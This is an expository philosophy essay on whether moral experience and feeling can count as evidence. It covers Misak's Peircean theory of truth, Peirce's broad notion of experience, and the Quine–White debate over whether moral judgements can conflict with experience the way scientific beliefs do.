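# Moral experience, feeling and testimony as evidence for moral belief

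## True belief as belief that would survive all inquiry

Moral epistemology asks whether anyone has knowledge of right and wrong, and what could count as evidence for a moral belief. In other fields, it is usually clear what counts as evidence. A chemist who thinks that a metal melts at 660 degrees can heat a sample and watch, but someone who thinks that a punishment is unjust has nothing so obvious to check. Some philosophers respond by treating ethics as a matter of pure reasoning, in which nobody's experience counts for much. More of them conclude that moral opinions vary too much from person to person to be true or false at all. Pragmatists hold that experience can support or undermine moral beliefs, as it can beliefs about metals, provided that "experience" covers more than what comes in through the senses.

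Pragmatism began in the United States in the 1870s with Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a logician and scientist. Peirce wrote little on ethics. In lectures of 1898 he left moral questions to instinct and sentiment, but by 1902 he thought there might be a science of them. Cheryl Misak, of the University of Toronto, has done more than any other philosopher to apply his theory of truth to morality. Her book *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000) contains the full theory. Her article *Experience, Narrative, and Ethical Deliberation* (2008), in the journal *Ethics*, restates it in a few pages before discussing what people can learn from one another's stories.

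### What "true" means here

In *How to Make our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce says that thought begins with the irritation of doubt and stops when it reaches belief. A belief in this sense is a settled habit, so someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin walks round it. If seeing a loaded cart cross the ice then unsettles this habit, she is in doubt again. A true belief is one that would stay settled. *Comments on Diana B. Heney*, a short discussion of a later book in this tradition, gives the usual summary, that truth is the opinion on which all who investigate would agree.

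Misak emphasizes how good the belief is more than whether people agree on it. She calls a true belief "the best that inquiry could do", as Henrik Rydenfelt quotes her in *Democracy and Moral Inquiry*, a critique of her book. She means the belief that fits best with all experience and argument. Such a belief is indefeasible, meaning that nothing would overturn it, however far people fruitfully pursued inquiry into it.

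On this account, a true belief is one that would survive all inquiry, whether or not the inquiry ever takes place. Suppose that every teacher in a school thinks it fair to read out the pupils' marks in class, from the lowest to the highest. The parents agree, and nobody has asked the pupils. The adults' agreement does not make the belief true. If hearing from the children at the bottom of the list would change the teachers' minds, and no later discovery would change them back, then the belief was false all along. It would be false even if the school closed before anybody thought to ask. By the same reasoning, a single dissenting teacher could be right when all the others are wrong.

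Misak offers this as an account of what people commit themselves to when they call a belief true, not as a dictionary definition of "true". She thinks the main rival theories leave this commitment out. According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true when it matches the facts. Misak objects that this allows a belief to be the best it could be and still fail to match the facts, a possibility that nothing could ever count for or against. Deflationists hold that "it is true that the ice is thin" adds nothing to "the ice is thin". Misak can accept that much, but she also wants to know how truth connects with asserting things and giving evidence for them, which deflationists do not set out to explain.

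The objection to the correspondence theory is not decisive everywhere. Many people will feel that there is a fact about how many leaves fell in some prehistoric forest, even if no inquiry could now recover the number. The objection is more persuasive in ethics, because an act whose wrongness no one's experience or argument could ever reveal would be wrong in a very strange sense. Misak grants that if there are moral facts, they depend heavily on human practices and human nature.

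### The argument from the nature of belief

From this account of truth Misak draws a conclusion about what moral believers owe to evidence. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. A true belief is one that would go on fitting with experience and argument.
3. So anyone who believes something commits herself to its holding up, and must therefore keep it open to whatever might speak for or against it.
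4. People treat their moral judgements as beliefs.
5. So moral judgements, too, must answer to experience and argument.

Misak calls the commitment to keep a belief open to evidence a constitutive norm of belief. A norm is constitutive when it helps make an activity what it is. For example, without the rule that bishops move diagonally, there would be no such thing as a bishop's move. In the same way, Misak thinks, responsiveness to reasons separates belief from other attitudes. A person can hope that a friend will recover even when the evidence is against it, but she cannot make herself believe it by resolving to do so if a coin lands heads. Misak also argues that if nothing could count for or against a belief, there would be no way to tell its content from that of any other belief.

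Misak supports the claim that people treat moral judgements as beliefs by pointing to ordinary habits. People give reasons for their moral views, use those views as premises, and think they can improve them. They also distinguish between thinking they are right and being right. Misak calls these habits marks of objectivity, and borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's remark that judging something valuable means judging that it is properly valued, which goes beyond noticing that one happens to value it.

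Rydenfelt thinks the argument goes wrong near the start. Even if to believe something is to believe that it is true, to dream something is perhaps also to dream that it is true, and nobody concludes that dreams aim at truth. The comparison shows that the equivalence alone is not enough to support the argument. It does less damage to the rest of Misak's case, because dreams lack the other features she mentions. Someone who dreams of a flood and learns on waking that there was none has no dream to revise, whereas someone who believed there was a flood has to give up that belief.

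The conclusion concerns what people commit themselves to when they hold moral beliefs, and it leaves open whether any moral belief is true. Misak describes the answerability of moral beliefs to experience as a regulative assumption of moral deliberation, which people have to make if their deliberating is to make sense. Such an assumption can be indispensable and still be false. If the argument works, it rules out the position of someone who keeps asserting moral views but refuses to hear anything against them. In the 2000 book, Misak builds a political argument on this. Since other people's experience may bear on one's own beliefs, everyone needs a chance to speak, and so believers have a reason to want democracy.

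### Belief and tenacity

In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce discussed people who refuse to hear anything against their views. He compared four methods of settling opinion. A person can cling to what she already thinks, which Peirce called tenacity. An institution can decide for everyone and enforce its decision. People can accept whatever seems agreeable to reason. Or they can use the method of science, in which something outside their own opinions determines what they conclude.

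Misak contrasts the first of these with belief. If the head of the school hears that some pupils dread the reading of the marks, and replies that the practice is fair and that no child's report could bear on the matter, then on Misak's account she does not genuinely believe that the practice is fair. She is merely holding on to that view. A colleague could be just as sure and still have a genuine belief, as long as something would shake her conviction. Misak applies the same test to religion. She first suggests that religious people have faith rather than belief, but then grants that a theist who offers reasons, and would reconsider if she met stronger ones, has a genuine belief.

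Rydenfelt objects that this view is neither Peirce's nor plausible. Peirce never denied that tenacity produces beliefs, and even admired its simplicity and directness, but he complained that it does not last. In a passage that *Knowledge of Education* reproduces, he wrote that the tenacious man will find that others think differently, and that "in some saner moment" it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his own. That is a prediction about how people behave around others, and it implies nothing about the meaning of "belief".

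Rydenfelt seems to be right about the word "belief". People often believe things stubbornly, and little follows from calling the head's state of mind something else. But Misak doesn't need to rename it. If openness to evidence is a norm of belief, the head may believe that the practice is fair and still fail to meet that norm, much as someone can make a promise and break it.

Rydenfelt's other example is harder for Misak. A man who takes his moral views from a holy book would change his mind if he found that he had misread the text. So his belief is sensitive to something outside himself, but not to the experience and arguments of other people. If Misak counts the text and private revelation as "experience", her claim that belief answers to experience becomes only the claim that belief answers to whatever it answers to. If she excludes them, she assumes a standard of evidence that the man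 rejects.

The argument from the nature of belief shows only that something must be able to count against a belief. We need a further argument to show that other people's experiences can. Peirce had the beginnings of one. Someone who follows an authority may notice that other peoples, in other ages, have obeyed other authorities with equal confidence, and his own then starts to look arbitrary. But this will persuade only someone who is troubled by the disagreement.

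### Denying that moral judgements are beliefs

A quicker way to escape Misak's conclusion is to accept everything she holds about belief but deny that it applies to moral judgements. Non-cognitivists reject cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. They hold that a person who calls the reading of the marks cruel is expressing disapproval, or something close to it, which does not have to fit the evidence in the way a belief does.

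Misak answers by pointing again to what people do. People who disagree about whether it is right to torture suspected terrorists look for reasons, and each thinks the other has missed something, whereas nobody looks for a mistake when one person prefers chocolate ice cream and another vanilla. People also doubt their own moral views and sometimes take them back. It is ordinary for a teacher to say "I thought it was fair, and I was wrong," and this sounds like correcting a belief.

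Diana Heney's *Toward a Pragmatist Metaethics* (2016) is the fullest later defence of this position, which it traces through Peirce and three other classical pragmatists. The introduction to *Experience, Moral Truths, and Principled Pragmatism*, Syndicate's symposium on the book, lists her three arguments for cognitivism: that moral judgement feels like an attempt to get something right, that people hold their moral assertions to a norm of truth, and that only a cognitivist can make sense of inferences from moral claims. She also holds that anyone inquiring into a moral question must assume that it has a true answer and that some reality constrains it, though she treats both assumptions as working hypotheses.

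Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the argument about inference to the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose a woman accepts that if lying is wrong, liars will suffer after death. She then comes to think that lying is wrong, and validly infers that liars will suffer. But if her new moral view is only a new attitude of disapproval, she has come to believe something about what will happen to people because her feelings changed, which is wishful thinking. Heney makes a similar point about correction. She argues that if moral remarks only voice attitudes, we could criticise when or how someone made a remark, but never what they said.

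Non-cognitivists can answer at least part of this. Rydenfelt notes that many of them, following Simon Blackburn, adopt the deflationary view of truth. On that view, to say it is true that cruelty is wrong is just to say that cruelty is wrong, which a non-cognitivist can also say. Non-cognitivists also hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval rather than report them, a distinction that some of Misak's and Heney's criticisms blur. Colin Koopman, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, doubts the appeal to how moral judgement feels, because how to describe moral experience is part of the dispute.

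So the facts about argument and self-correction count heavily against the view that moral talk is mere exclamation, but much less against careful non-cognitivism. The careful non-cognitivist still faces the question of evidence, however. Once she allows that people make moral mistakes and can improve their attitudes, she has to explain why the pupils' account of the marks should affect the teachers' approval. Misak asks nearly the same question about beliefs.

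### Why the evidence need not be certain

Misak holds that all evidence is defeasible, even if a true belief is one that nothing would overturn. Evidence counts for a belief, but more evidence can outweigh it or explain it away. If a young teacher winces when the lowest mark is read out, her wince is some reason to think that the practice is cruel, but it is a weaker reason if she winces whenever anyone speaks in public. Misak treats sense perception in the same way. Someone who reports seeing Harry in the bar may have seen another man.

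Defeasible evidence can support an indefeasible belief. Evidence is defeasible if later findings could undermine the support it gives a belief, while a belief is indefeasible if it would survive the discovery of everything relevant. A glimpse of something grey in a hedge is poor evidence of a cat, because a second look might reveal a bag. But if there is a cat, further looking would only confirm the belief. Nobody can tell when inquiry has gone far enough, so a person may hold an indefeasible belief without ever being in a position to know that it is indefeasible.

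Someone who loses sight of the difference can make two mistakes. One is to reject moral experience because it sometimes misleads people. Misak points out that the same reasoning would rule out medical trials, since commercial pressure often leads researchers to falsify or withhold data. The other is to treat a powerful experience as conclusive. Misak had argued, from her own weeks in intensive care, that doctors should sometimes override the wishes of gravely ill patients. She still thinks it would be very odd to regard that as proved, and she allows that enough counterargument could lead her to say she was wrong.

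## Experience as whatever compels a judgement

What it means to say that moral beliefs must answer to experience depends on what counts as experience. Misak takes a broad definition from Peirce, on which an experience is any judgement that forces itself on a person without their choosing it, whether or not it comes through the senses. She defines it this way because sensory experience alone would give ethics very little to answer to. A bystander can see a slap and hear a cry, but cannot see or hear that the slap is wrong.

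Peirce worked the idea out at length in 1903, in a manuscript about telepathy. A physicist and the psychologist William James had been arguing in a magazine about psychical research. One of Peirce's questions was whether a hallucination could ever be more than accidentally true. To answer it, he needed an account of perception that did not assume that what people perceive is real. The manuscript came out only in 1958, in his *Collected Papers*. The notes to a Portuguese translation, *Telepatia e percepção* (2017), date its writing to a few months after his Harvard lectures on pragmatism.

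### From the chair to the judgement

Peirce describes sitting at his table, writing, and seeing a yellow chair with a green cushion on the other side. What he sees adds to his knowledge. He cannot help acknowledging it, even though it comes with no reason to do so. He says an axiom of geometry is different because it at least seems reasonable.

Peirce calls what he sees a percept. A percept is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe or doubt it. He forms a belief only when he thinks "that appears to be a yellow chair", and that thought separates the colour from the chair, leaves out the exact shade, and uses a word that fits countless other things. He can't check the thought against the percept, because as soon as he thinks about the percept he is judging it again. In a passage of 1902 that Misak quotes, Peirce says he has to be content with "crude and possibly erroneous thoughts" about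 what his percepts were.

The first thing anyone can use as evidence is a perceptual judgement, the fallible judgement a person finds herself making when something strikes her. Her concepts have already shaped it. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, from the Harvard lectures, Peirce describes a figure his father once drew for a class. The finished drawing was a single winding line, but it looked like a stone wall, and the interpretation seemed to come with the line. Peirce adds that he never hears the clock in his study strike unless it strikes the wrong hour, and that most people miss misprints because their eyes correct them. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that raw sensation can justify beliefs by itself. *Concepts in Pragmatism* says the classical pragmatists had challenged that idea independently of him.

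Peirce says that people have no choice but to defer to their perceptual judgements, even though these can be wrong from the start. Someone who looks at the chair cannot help judging that it looks yellow. Peirce compares the judgement to a weathercock, which the wind turns without giving it reasons. In another passage that Misak cites, he says that such signs assure us that something real is close by but give no insight into what it is. A man who walks into something in a dark room is in roughly this position, since he knows that there is an obstacle but may be wrong in thinking that it is the piano.

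Misak uses a distinction from the philosopher Dorothy Emmet between what is "brute and stubborn" and what is "bare and naked". A judgement is brute if the person cannot wish it away, and would be bare if it involved no interpretation. The man's judgement that he has hit the piano is brute, since he did not decide to make it, but it is far from bare, since it depends on his knowing what a piano is and on where he thinks his own is. Empiricists who wanted experience to be certain needed it to be bare. Some of them fell back on reports such as "blue, here, now", but Misak notes that these are certain only if they concern how things seem to the speaker, rather than the world the empiricists had wanted to know about.

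With certainty gone, Peirce allows for a wider class of experiences that share the character of perception. This class includes whatever exerts a force on people's thinking, and he does not say that the force has to come through the senses. He does not prove that the senses are inessential, however, since someone could agree that concepts shape all perception and still reserve the word "experience" for judgements that begin in a sense organ. *Perception, Empiricism, and Pragmatist Realism* (Grigoriev, 2011) shows that Peirce's friend Chauncey Wright, a firm empiricist, already thought that earlier beliefs shape what people perceive. Leaving the senses out of the definition of "experience" is a choice, and its merits depend on which cases the wider definition groups together.

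### Litmus paper, electrons, a diagram and a child

A student dips litmus paper in vinegar and finds herself judging that it has turned red. She chose to dip the paper, but she couldn't choose its colour. This is the simplest kind of case, and almost any theory of experience covers it.

A physicist looks at a photograph from a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave trails of droplets, and judges at once that an electron went through. Her visitor sees a thin curved line. The physicist could give reasons if he asked, but she did not go through them before making the judgement. Years of training gave her the concept of an electron track, and now that she has it, the judgement comes without her choosing it. She would take it back if a colleague pointed out that the line curves the wrong way for a negative charge.

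The senses matter much less in mathematics. Peirce thought that mathematicians experiment on diagrams, on paper or in the imagination, and observe what happens. Suppose that a boy draws a lopsided four-sided figure, marks the midpoint of each side, and joins the midpoints in order. To his surprise, he gets a parallelogram. He tries a more lopsided figure and gets another. He could have drawn the figures in any shape he liked, but he could not make the midpoints form anything else. He saw the pencil marks, but what surprised him concerns all four-sided figures, and he could have discovered it by imagining the figures instead of drawing them.

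Experience of this sort is fallible too. A well-known fallacy "proves" that every triangle has two equal sides, and it convinces people because the usual drawing puts a point inside the triangle that should fall outside it. The boy can protect himself against such mistakes with a proof. If he draws a diagonal of his figure, he can show that two of the new sides are parallel to it and half its length, and the rest follows. He then has a reason to believe what at first merely struck him as true, though each step of the proof still has to strike him as following from the one before.

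Suppose a woman turns a corner and sees some teenagers dangling a small child's schoolbag over a canal. They snatch it away whenever he reaches for it, and laugh when he cries. She judges that this is cruel. She did not decide to think so, and she did not get there by applying a principle about the treatment of children. She may be mistaken, since they could be rehearsing a scene for a film. This counts as experience in the broad sense whether or not she literally sees the cruelty, as she sees the bag. It is enough that the judgement came to her as the physicist's did, through concepts she already had and without her choosing it.

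The cases are only partly alike. The physicist has colleagues, instruments and a theory of how particles make droplets, and the boy can look for a proof. The woman can find out whether the teenagers are acting by looking again and asking them what they are doing, but that would not settle what to say to someone who knows all the facts and thinks the child needs toughening up.

### Two ways a moral judgement can compel

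The woman's judgement is an immediate response, the first kind of moral compulsion that Misak describes. Misak also includes arguments and imagined cases that a person finds he cannot resist. Suppose the head of the school is still defending the reading out of pupils' marks, and a colleague asks him to imagine a similar practice for the staff. Each term someone would rank the teachers by their pupils' results and read out the names at assembly, starting with the worst. He finds that he cannot call this fair. He looks for a difference between the two practices but cannot find one he believes in. He has had to make a judgement he did not want to make, even though nothing has happened in front of him.

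This second kind of compulsion is close to the boy's experience with his diagram. In both cases, someone freely sets up an imaginary situation and then finds that the result is not up to him. Misak says in the 2008 article that people's responses to hypothetical cases can be data, just as stories of real events can. She calls some responses "rational", for want of a better word.

Peirce's wording makes the second kind harder to include. Misak quotes him as saying that the wider class covers any matter of cognition that "exerts a force upon us", but her quotation ends before he adds that the force tends to make us acknowledge the thing "without any adequate reason". A good argument supplies a reason, which is why Peirce kept axioms apart from percepts. If the head changes his mind because the argument is sound, he has responded to a reason, and calling that an experience seems to erase the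 distinction between experience and argument.

The best way to rescue the second kind is to divide it into steps. The head's verdict on the imagined staff ranking came to him without a reason, so it fits Peirce's description well. His step from that verdict to a conclusion about the pupils is an inference, which people can criticise like any other. But it also relies on his finding that he can see no relevant difference between the two practices when he compares them. Much the same is true of the boy's proof. A compelling moral argument therefore contains experiences in the broad sense, but the argument as a whole is not one.

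### Why the definition is so thin

Many people judge whether ethics has any evidence by asking whether it has anything like scientific observation and measurement. Misak thinks this begs the question, because a definition of experience that mentions the sense organs rules out moral evidence before anyone has looked at how moral deliberation works. She considers Quine's definition of an observation sentence, which depends on whether witnesses agree on the spot and so does not mention the senses, but she prefers Peirce's account because it relies only on the force of the judgement.

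Mathematics makes this approach look reasonable. A definition modelled on the laboratory would imply that the boy with his midpoints had no experience of his subject, although he plainly found something that he had not put there. A minimal definition covers the laboratory, the diagram and the canal, and leaves open how the three differ. But it is not very informative, because calling a moral judgement an experience in this sense means only that a person should take it into account. The definition doesn't settle how much weight she should give the judgement, or whether it deserves anything like the trust she places in litmus paper.

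### Hallucination, obsession, indoctrination and prejudice

Many judgements that force themselves on people are worthless. Peirce knew this, since he was writing about telepathy, and he did not define experience so as to exclude such cases. He says that a hallucination and a real perception do not differ in themselves in any way that matters to logic. They differ in what happens afterwards. A woman who hallucinates a cat on the bed will expect her husband to see it too, and he will not. The hallucination still counts as an experience, but other experiences override it.

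Something like this happened to Misak during her weeks in intensive care. She suffered from delirium, with psychotic episodes followed by bouts of paranoia. At the time she desperately wanted a part in the decisions about her treatment, and she passed the tests doctors use to decide whether a patient is competent. Later, to her surprise, she thought it would have been better if the doctors had not followed her wishes. She gives more weight to the later judgement because delirium explains so much about the earlier one, and people can recognise delirium without first settling any moral question. When two healthy people have opposite reactions and no such explanation is available, it will be much harder to decide which experience should count for more.

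Obsession is a less serious problem for the broad notion of experience than it looks. A man who goes back four times to check the stove usually knows that he turned it off. He cannot stop thinking that it might be on, but he does not accept the thought. An urge or an anxiety compels him to check, but it does not compel him to judge that the stove is on, so it is not experience in the broad sense. Some obsessions do compel a judgement, as when someone feels certain that she has done something unforgivable but cannot say what. Peirce would have to count that as experience, and then point out how badly it fits with everything else she knows about her life.

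Indoctrination is a problem because somebody has arranged for the judgement to feel compelling. *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* gives the mild example of some politicians who convey an idea while carefully never putting it into words, so that a reporter later swears in good faith that he heard them say it. A child whose elders teach him that the people across the river are filthy may grow up unable to see them in any other way. We can't reject his judgement simply because training produced it, since training produced the physicist's judgement too. But if electron tracks had regularly turned out to be something else, the physicist's teachers would have changed what they taught, whereas the boy's elders would go on teaching him the same thing whatever the people across the river were like. Asking whether the teaching would have changed if it had proved wrong is a useful test, but it takes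 a good deal of knowledge about how a judgement came about, which the person making it often lacks.

Prejudice is the hardest of the four, because it can arise without anyone planning it and it does not feel like an intrusion. A shopkeeper thinks she can just see that certain customers are thieves. She watches them more closely, so they are the ones she catches, and her experience seems to confirm what she already thought. Peirce remarks that visual illusions wear off when people look at the same figure many times, but the shopkeeper's illusion could last for her whole career, because the way she looks affects what she finds. Nothing in how her judgement feels to her distinguishes it from that of the woman at the canal. The definition therefore has to count both as experience, and anyone who wants to accept one and reject the other needs grounds beyond what either woman felt.

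### The objection that compulsion is no evidence

These cases suggest a more general objection. If a person cannot help judging an act to be cruel, that seems to show something about her upbringing, or perhaps her mood, and nothing about the act. Peirce made a similar point about ordinary sight in a 1903 remark that Grigoriev discusses. He said that what a person sees is an image, and that there is "no logic in saying that your proposition is proved by the image". Grigoriev draws the awkward consequence that a perceptual judgement appears to rest on the image, as a conclusion rests on its premises, when it looks as though the image, or the process behind it, merely caused the judgement.

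As it stands, the objection would also rule out thermometer readings as evidence about the weather. The height of the mercury is a fact about the thermometer, but it is also excellent evidence about the weather, because the mercury rises when the air gets warmer. In the same way, a fact about a believer can be evidence about something else if her judgements vary with that thing. The critic should ask whether there is any reason to think that people tend to feel compelled to call acts cruel when the acts really are cruel. In the case of sight, a theory of light and the eye explains why people usually get things right. Misak concedes that ethics has no causal theory of this kind.

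Misak has two replies. The first is that nobody in any field can begin anywhere else. The theory of light and the eye rests on observations scientists made with their eyes, so even with sight we use our perceptual judgements to show that they are reliable. She admits that this is pulling ourselves up by our own bootstraps, and that we do even more of it in ethics. Peirce had argued in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868) that nobody can begin by doubting everything. People have to start with the prejudices they actually have, and they need a positive reason to doubt one before giving it up.

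This reply answers the critic who rejects moral experience because it has no foundation outside itself, since by that standard he would have to reject sight as well. It allows people to start from what strikes them, but it does not show that they will reach the truth. Astrologers also start from what strikes them, and centuries of careful work have not made their judgements of character any more accurate. The judgements of sight, by contrast, agree with those of touch and of instruments, and the theory that people built on them predicts when sight will fail, for instance in a mirage. In ethics, factors such as fatigue and self-interest explain why people go wrong, but it is much less clear that anything comparable explains why they sometimes get things right.

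The second reply is that a compelled judgement has only provisional standing, which it keeps only if it fits with experience as a whole. A single judgement may show only what the person making it is like. But if it agrees with her calmer judgements and with those of people in other positions, it is harder to attribute to her mood or upbringing. Misak points out that perceptual judgements mostly do not mislead people, and that when they do, people can usually find out why.

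Fit is a better test than the strength of the feeling, but it can lead us to reject good evidence or accept a prejudice. Peirce recalls in the telepathy manuscript that physicists once scorned reports of stones falling from the sky, some from good witnesses, because nothing else in physics agreed with them. Then the physicist Ernst Chladni catalogued the reports. Most would not have convinced a scientist alone, but together they showed that stones do fall from the sky, and scientists began to investigate. Anyone who insisted on fit too early would have thrown away good evidence. Conversely, in a town where everyone shares the shopkeeper's prejudice, her judgement will fit well with the experience of those around her, but this agreement is much weaker evidence if the same upbringing produced all their judgements.

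There is also a risk that a judgement will count only so far as it fits with other beliefs, so that it makes no difference whether it forced itself on someone or was made up. Grigoriev warns that reports of experience cannot be a foundation for knowledge, even a fallible one, if they get all their force from their relation to other sentences that people already hold true. Compulsion does, however, have a modest role of its own.

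People cannot make an unchosen judgement come out the way they want, so it can conflict with what they already believe. The staff ranking went against the head's opinion, and Misak's later reaction went against her earlier wishes. This gives us some reason to consider such judgements, but how much they should count depends on the rest of the evidence.

### Whether the notion excludes anything

This broad definition of experience revives Rydenfelt's worry that Misak's main claim is empty. Rydenfelt's believer in a holy book can say that God's voice forced itself on him, and the shopkeeper can say the same of her suspicions. And if we sort good experiences from bad ones by which of them people find convincing on reflection, we are still relying only on what people feel compelled to judge.

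The claim does rule out a few things. A man who adopts a moral opinion because his party has announced it, when nothing about the matter ever struck him as right or wrong, is not answering to experience even in the broad sense. Neither is someone who is horrified by what she is doing but refuses to treat her horror as evidence. But these are failures in how people hold their views, and a sincere fanatic may avoid both.

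To exclude more, Misak needs another requirement, which she takes from the British philosopher David Wiggins. Wiggins argues that if something really is so, it must be able to strike other people as it struck me, or I must be able to explain why it can't. The shopkeeper would have to explain why the customers' friends and neighbours, who know them far better, do not see them as thieves. The believer would have to explain why God's voice has not reached everyone else who listened for it.

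This requirement comes from the idea that there is something to get right, and that idea is not part of the definition of experience. The requirement will not silence everyone, since the believer can reply that the others are too sinful to hear, and the shopkeeper can reply that the neighbours are covering up for their friends. Both replies would work equally well whatever anyone else reported, which counts against them. The physicist can also say that her visitor cannot see the electron because he has had no training, but he can take the training and find out whether she was right.

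## Whether experience can conflict with a moral belief as it can with a scientific one

If experience can test moral beliefs, some experiences must be able to count against them. This often happens in science. Suppose a student expects litmus paper to turn red in a jar of liquid, but it stays blue. Philosophers call her experience recalcitrant because it conflicts with what her beliefs led her to expect. She can't choose what she saw, but she can give up any of her beliefs about the jar, so she must either change some belief or explain the experience away.

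The head of the school seems to have had a recalcitrant experience too. He believed that reading out the pupils' marks was fair, so he expected to find a similar ranking of the staff fair, but he could not. The philosophers W. V. Quine (1908–2000) and Morton White (1917–2016), who had been colleagues at Harvard, argued from the same theory of evidence but disagreed about whether such moral cases are really like scientific ones.

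### What a failed prediction leaves open

The student expected the paper to turn red because she believed that the jar held vinegar, that vinegar is an acid, and that acids turn blue litmus red. She also assumed that the paper was in good condition and the light was normal. Her prediction follows only from all these beliefs together. When the paper stays blue, she can work out that at least one of them is false, but not which one. This is an example of holism, the view that beliefs are tested against experience in groups, so a conflict with experience never determines which belief to give up.

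Under holism, some choices about which belief to give up are still more sensible than others. The student can dip a strip from the same packet in lemon juice. If that strip also stays blue, she has reason to blame the paper, and if it turns red, she will start to wonder what is in the jar. This test also relies on background beliefs, but some of them are different, so after a few such tests the false belief would go undetected only by a strange coincidence.

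Quine applied holism to subjects that seem to have nothing to do with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that, on his view, no particular experience confirms that 2 + 2 = 4. Arithmetic is justified because it helps our beliefs as a whole to deal with experience. Quine thought we could in principle give it up, though we can't imagine doing so because almost every other systematic body of knowledge depends on it. He compared a person's beliefs to a web, with arithmetic and logic near the centre and reports of what she observes at the edge.

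The reports at the edge are observation sentences, Quine's term for sentences that witnesses of the same scene will accept or reject on the spot. "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit" are examples. "There's milk in the refrigerator" is not, because when the door is shut people's answers depend on what they remember. Observation sentences matter because two chemists with rival theories can look at the paper and agree that it is blue. Quine thought ethics had no such sentences.

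### Quine's charge

Quine wrote only one essay on ethics, *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978). It begins with a dog that takes no interest in a turnip behind a tree. The dog may not know the turnip is there, or he may not want it. Quine uses the example to separate belief from valuation, then asks where moral values come from. Alican (2021) summarises Quine's answer in *Quine on Ethics*, a book-length defence of the essay. People are born liking some things and disliking others, and they acquire their other values through training. A child who shares her toys to please her parents may come to value sharing for its own sake. Since every society presses its members to conform, moral values vary less than tastes in food or art.

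People disagree about moral matters, and sometimes one person is torn. At such times, Quine says, one regrets "the methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientist can test a prediction against the course of nature, which does not depend on the theory behind the prediction. But in ethics, he says, "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves." A teacher who wants to know whether it is fair to read marks aloud in class can watch it happen, hear the names and see the children's faces. But to judge whether it is fair, she also needs a moral standard, such as that it is wrong to humiliate a child for doing badly, and a colleague who defends the practice may reject that standard.

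Alican finds four claims in Quine's short passage, about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and thinks they all fundamentally concern the role of observation. On truth, for instance, Quine says that science has some claim to correspond to the facts because of its links with observation, whereas moral beliefs can at best cohere, or fit with one another.

The charge does not cover all of ethics. If two teachers agree that the marks should make pupils work harder, they can find out whether reading them aloud has that effect. Owen Flanagan, the first of Quine's critics to discuss the essay at length, wanted to extend this kind of test to ethics as a whole. He proposed that practice should play the part in ethics that observation plays in science, so we would test a theory of the good life by how well it works. *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* (Oyedola and Oyedola, 2012) reconstructs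 the exchange between Flanagan and Roger Gibson, who replied on Quine's behalf. Gibson argued that a theory "works" if it brings about what people want, so the test covers only means and leaves the final ends without justification.

Gibson's reply is fair, but the line between means and ends is less fixed than he makes it look. A man may want wealth for its own sake, acquire it, and find that it was not worth wanting, though no one has shown him that it failed as a means to something else. Quine could say that the man's likes have merely changed, but the man will probably say that he was mistaken. White's argument starts from such experiences.

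### The mother's argument, line by line

White thought that Quine had stopped too early, because people's beliefs have to fit their feelings of moral obligation as well as what they see and hear. He gave an example in a 1981 book and returned to it in an essay that he later reprinted in *From a Philosophical Point of View*. *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) sets out the example in a study of White's dispute with Quine. A woman has had an abortion, and someone reasons about it roughly as follows.

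1. Anyone who ends a human being's life does something wrong.
2. The mother ended the life of the fetus she was carrying.
3. Every living fetus that a woman carries is a human being.
4. So the mother ended a human being's life.
5. So the mother did something wrong.

The first line is a moral principle. White treats the next three as descriptions, and the last is a moral verdict on a particular act. Anyone who accepts the first three lines is committed to the fifth. But suppose the mother, who had accepted them all, feels that she has done nothing wrong. In White's view, her feeling has the same role as the blue litmus paper. It conflicts with the conclusion, so something has to change, but the conflict does not determine what.

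She could give up the principle in line 1, or restrict it. If she thinks people may kill in self-defence, she already has a reason to think it is too sweeping. She could deny line 2 if she learned that the fetus had died before the operation. She could also deny line 3. She can't deny line 4 by itself, because it follows from lines 2 and 3. White adds that she could give up the law of logic that takes her from the premises to the conclusion, as Quine allowed a physicist to do, though it is hard to imagine an abortion leading anyone to do that.

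White insists that the mother could also keep all five lines and reject the feeling. Someone who says "This looks red" may later withdraw the statement because too much else counts against it, and a report of moral feeling is no more certain. The mother might conclude that what she took for a clear conscience was only relief. So White does not treat feelings as the final test of moral principles, just as a chemist does not treat a single strip of paper as final.

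The most surprising option is the denial of line 3. White says that a person may change her description of an act because of her moral assessment of it, which sounds like wishful thinking. Whether it is depends on what line 3 means. If it means that a fetus is a living organism of the human species, it is a biological claim, and the mother's feelings are irrelevant to it. If it means that a fetus has the moral standing of a person, her reaction may be relevant, but then line 3 is not a description in the way that line 2 is. White could welcome this, since he denies that there is a sharp boundary between describing and evaluating. But line 3 can't be both factual enough to make the revision striking and moral enough to make it reasonable. According to Pihlström's *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture* (2011), White himself thought that people would rarely have to give up a description to save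 a moral principle.

The comparison with litmus is also weak because the student could predict the colour from her beliefs, while the mother cannot predict from the five lines what she will feel. Some people commit murder without remorse. To treat the mother's clear conscience as a failed prediction, White needs an extra belief, perhaps that a person who is well and understands what she has done will feel that it was wrong if it was wrong. This is a background belief, like the student's belief that her paper was in good condition, but it is much less secure.

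White does not need a theory about how wrongdoers feel if the mother does more than fail to feel guilty. Suppose she thinks the matter over and finds herself judging that she did nothing wrong. This judgement contradicts line 5 without any such theory. She did not choose it, and she may not have wanted it, for instance if her church teaches the opposite. It is therefore an experience in the broad sense that Misak takes from Peirce. It is also recalcitrant, because the mother must either give up one of the premises or explain the judgement away. Moral beliefs can conflict with experience in at least this sense.

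### "That's outrageous"

Quine could accept all this and still deny that the conflict tests anything. Sinclair discusses Quine's 1986 reply to White in detail. Suppose two descriptive beliefs clash with a moral one. Quine says all three count as empirical only if we can say what each implies about what people will observe. A scientific belief implies a sentence that joins two observation sentences, such as "Whenever you dip blue litmus in vinegar, it turns red." A moral belief would need to imply a similar sentence, so there would have to be moral observation sentences.

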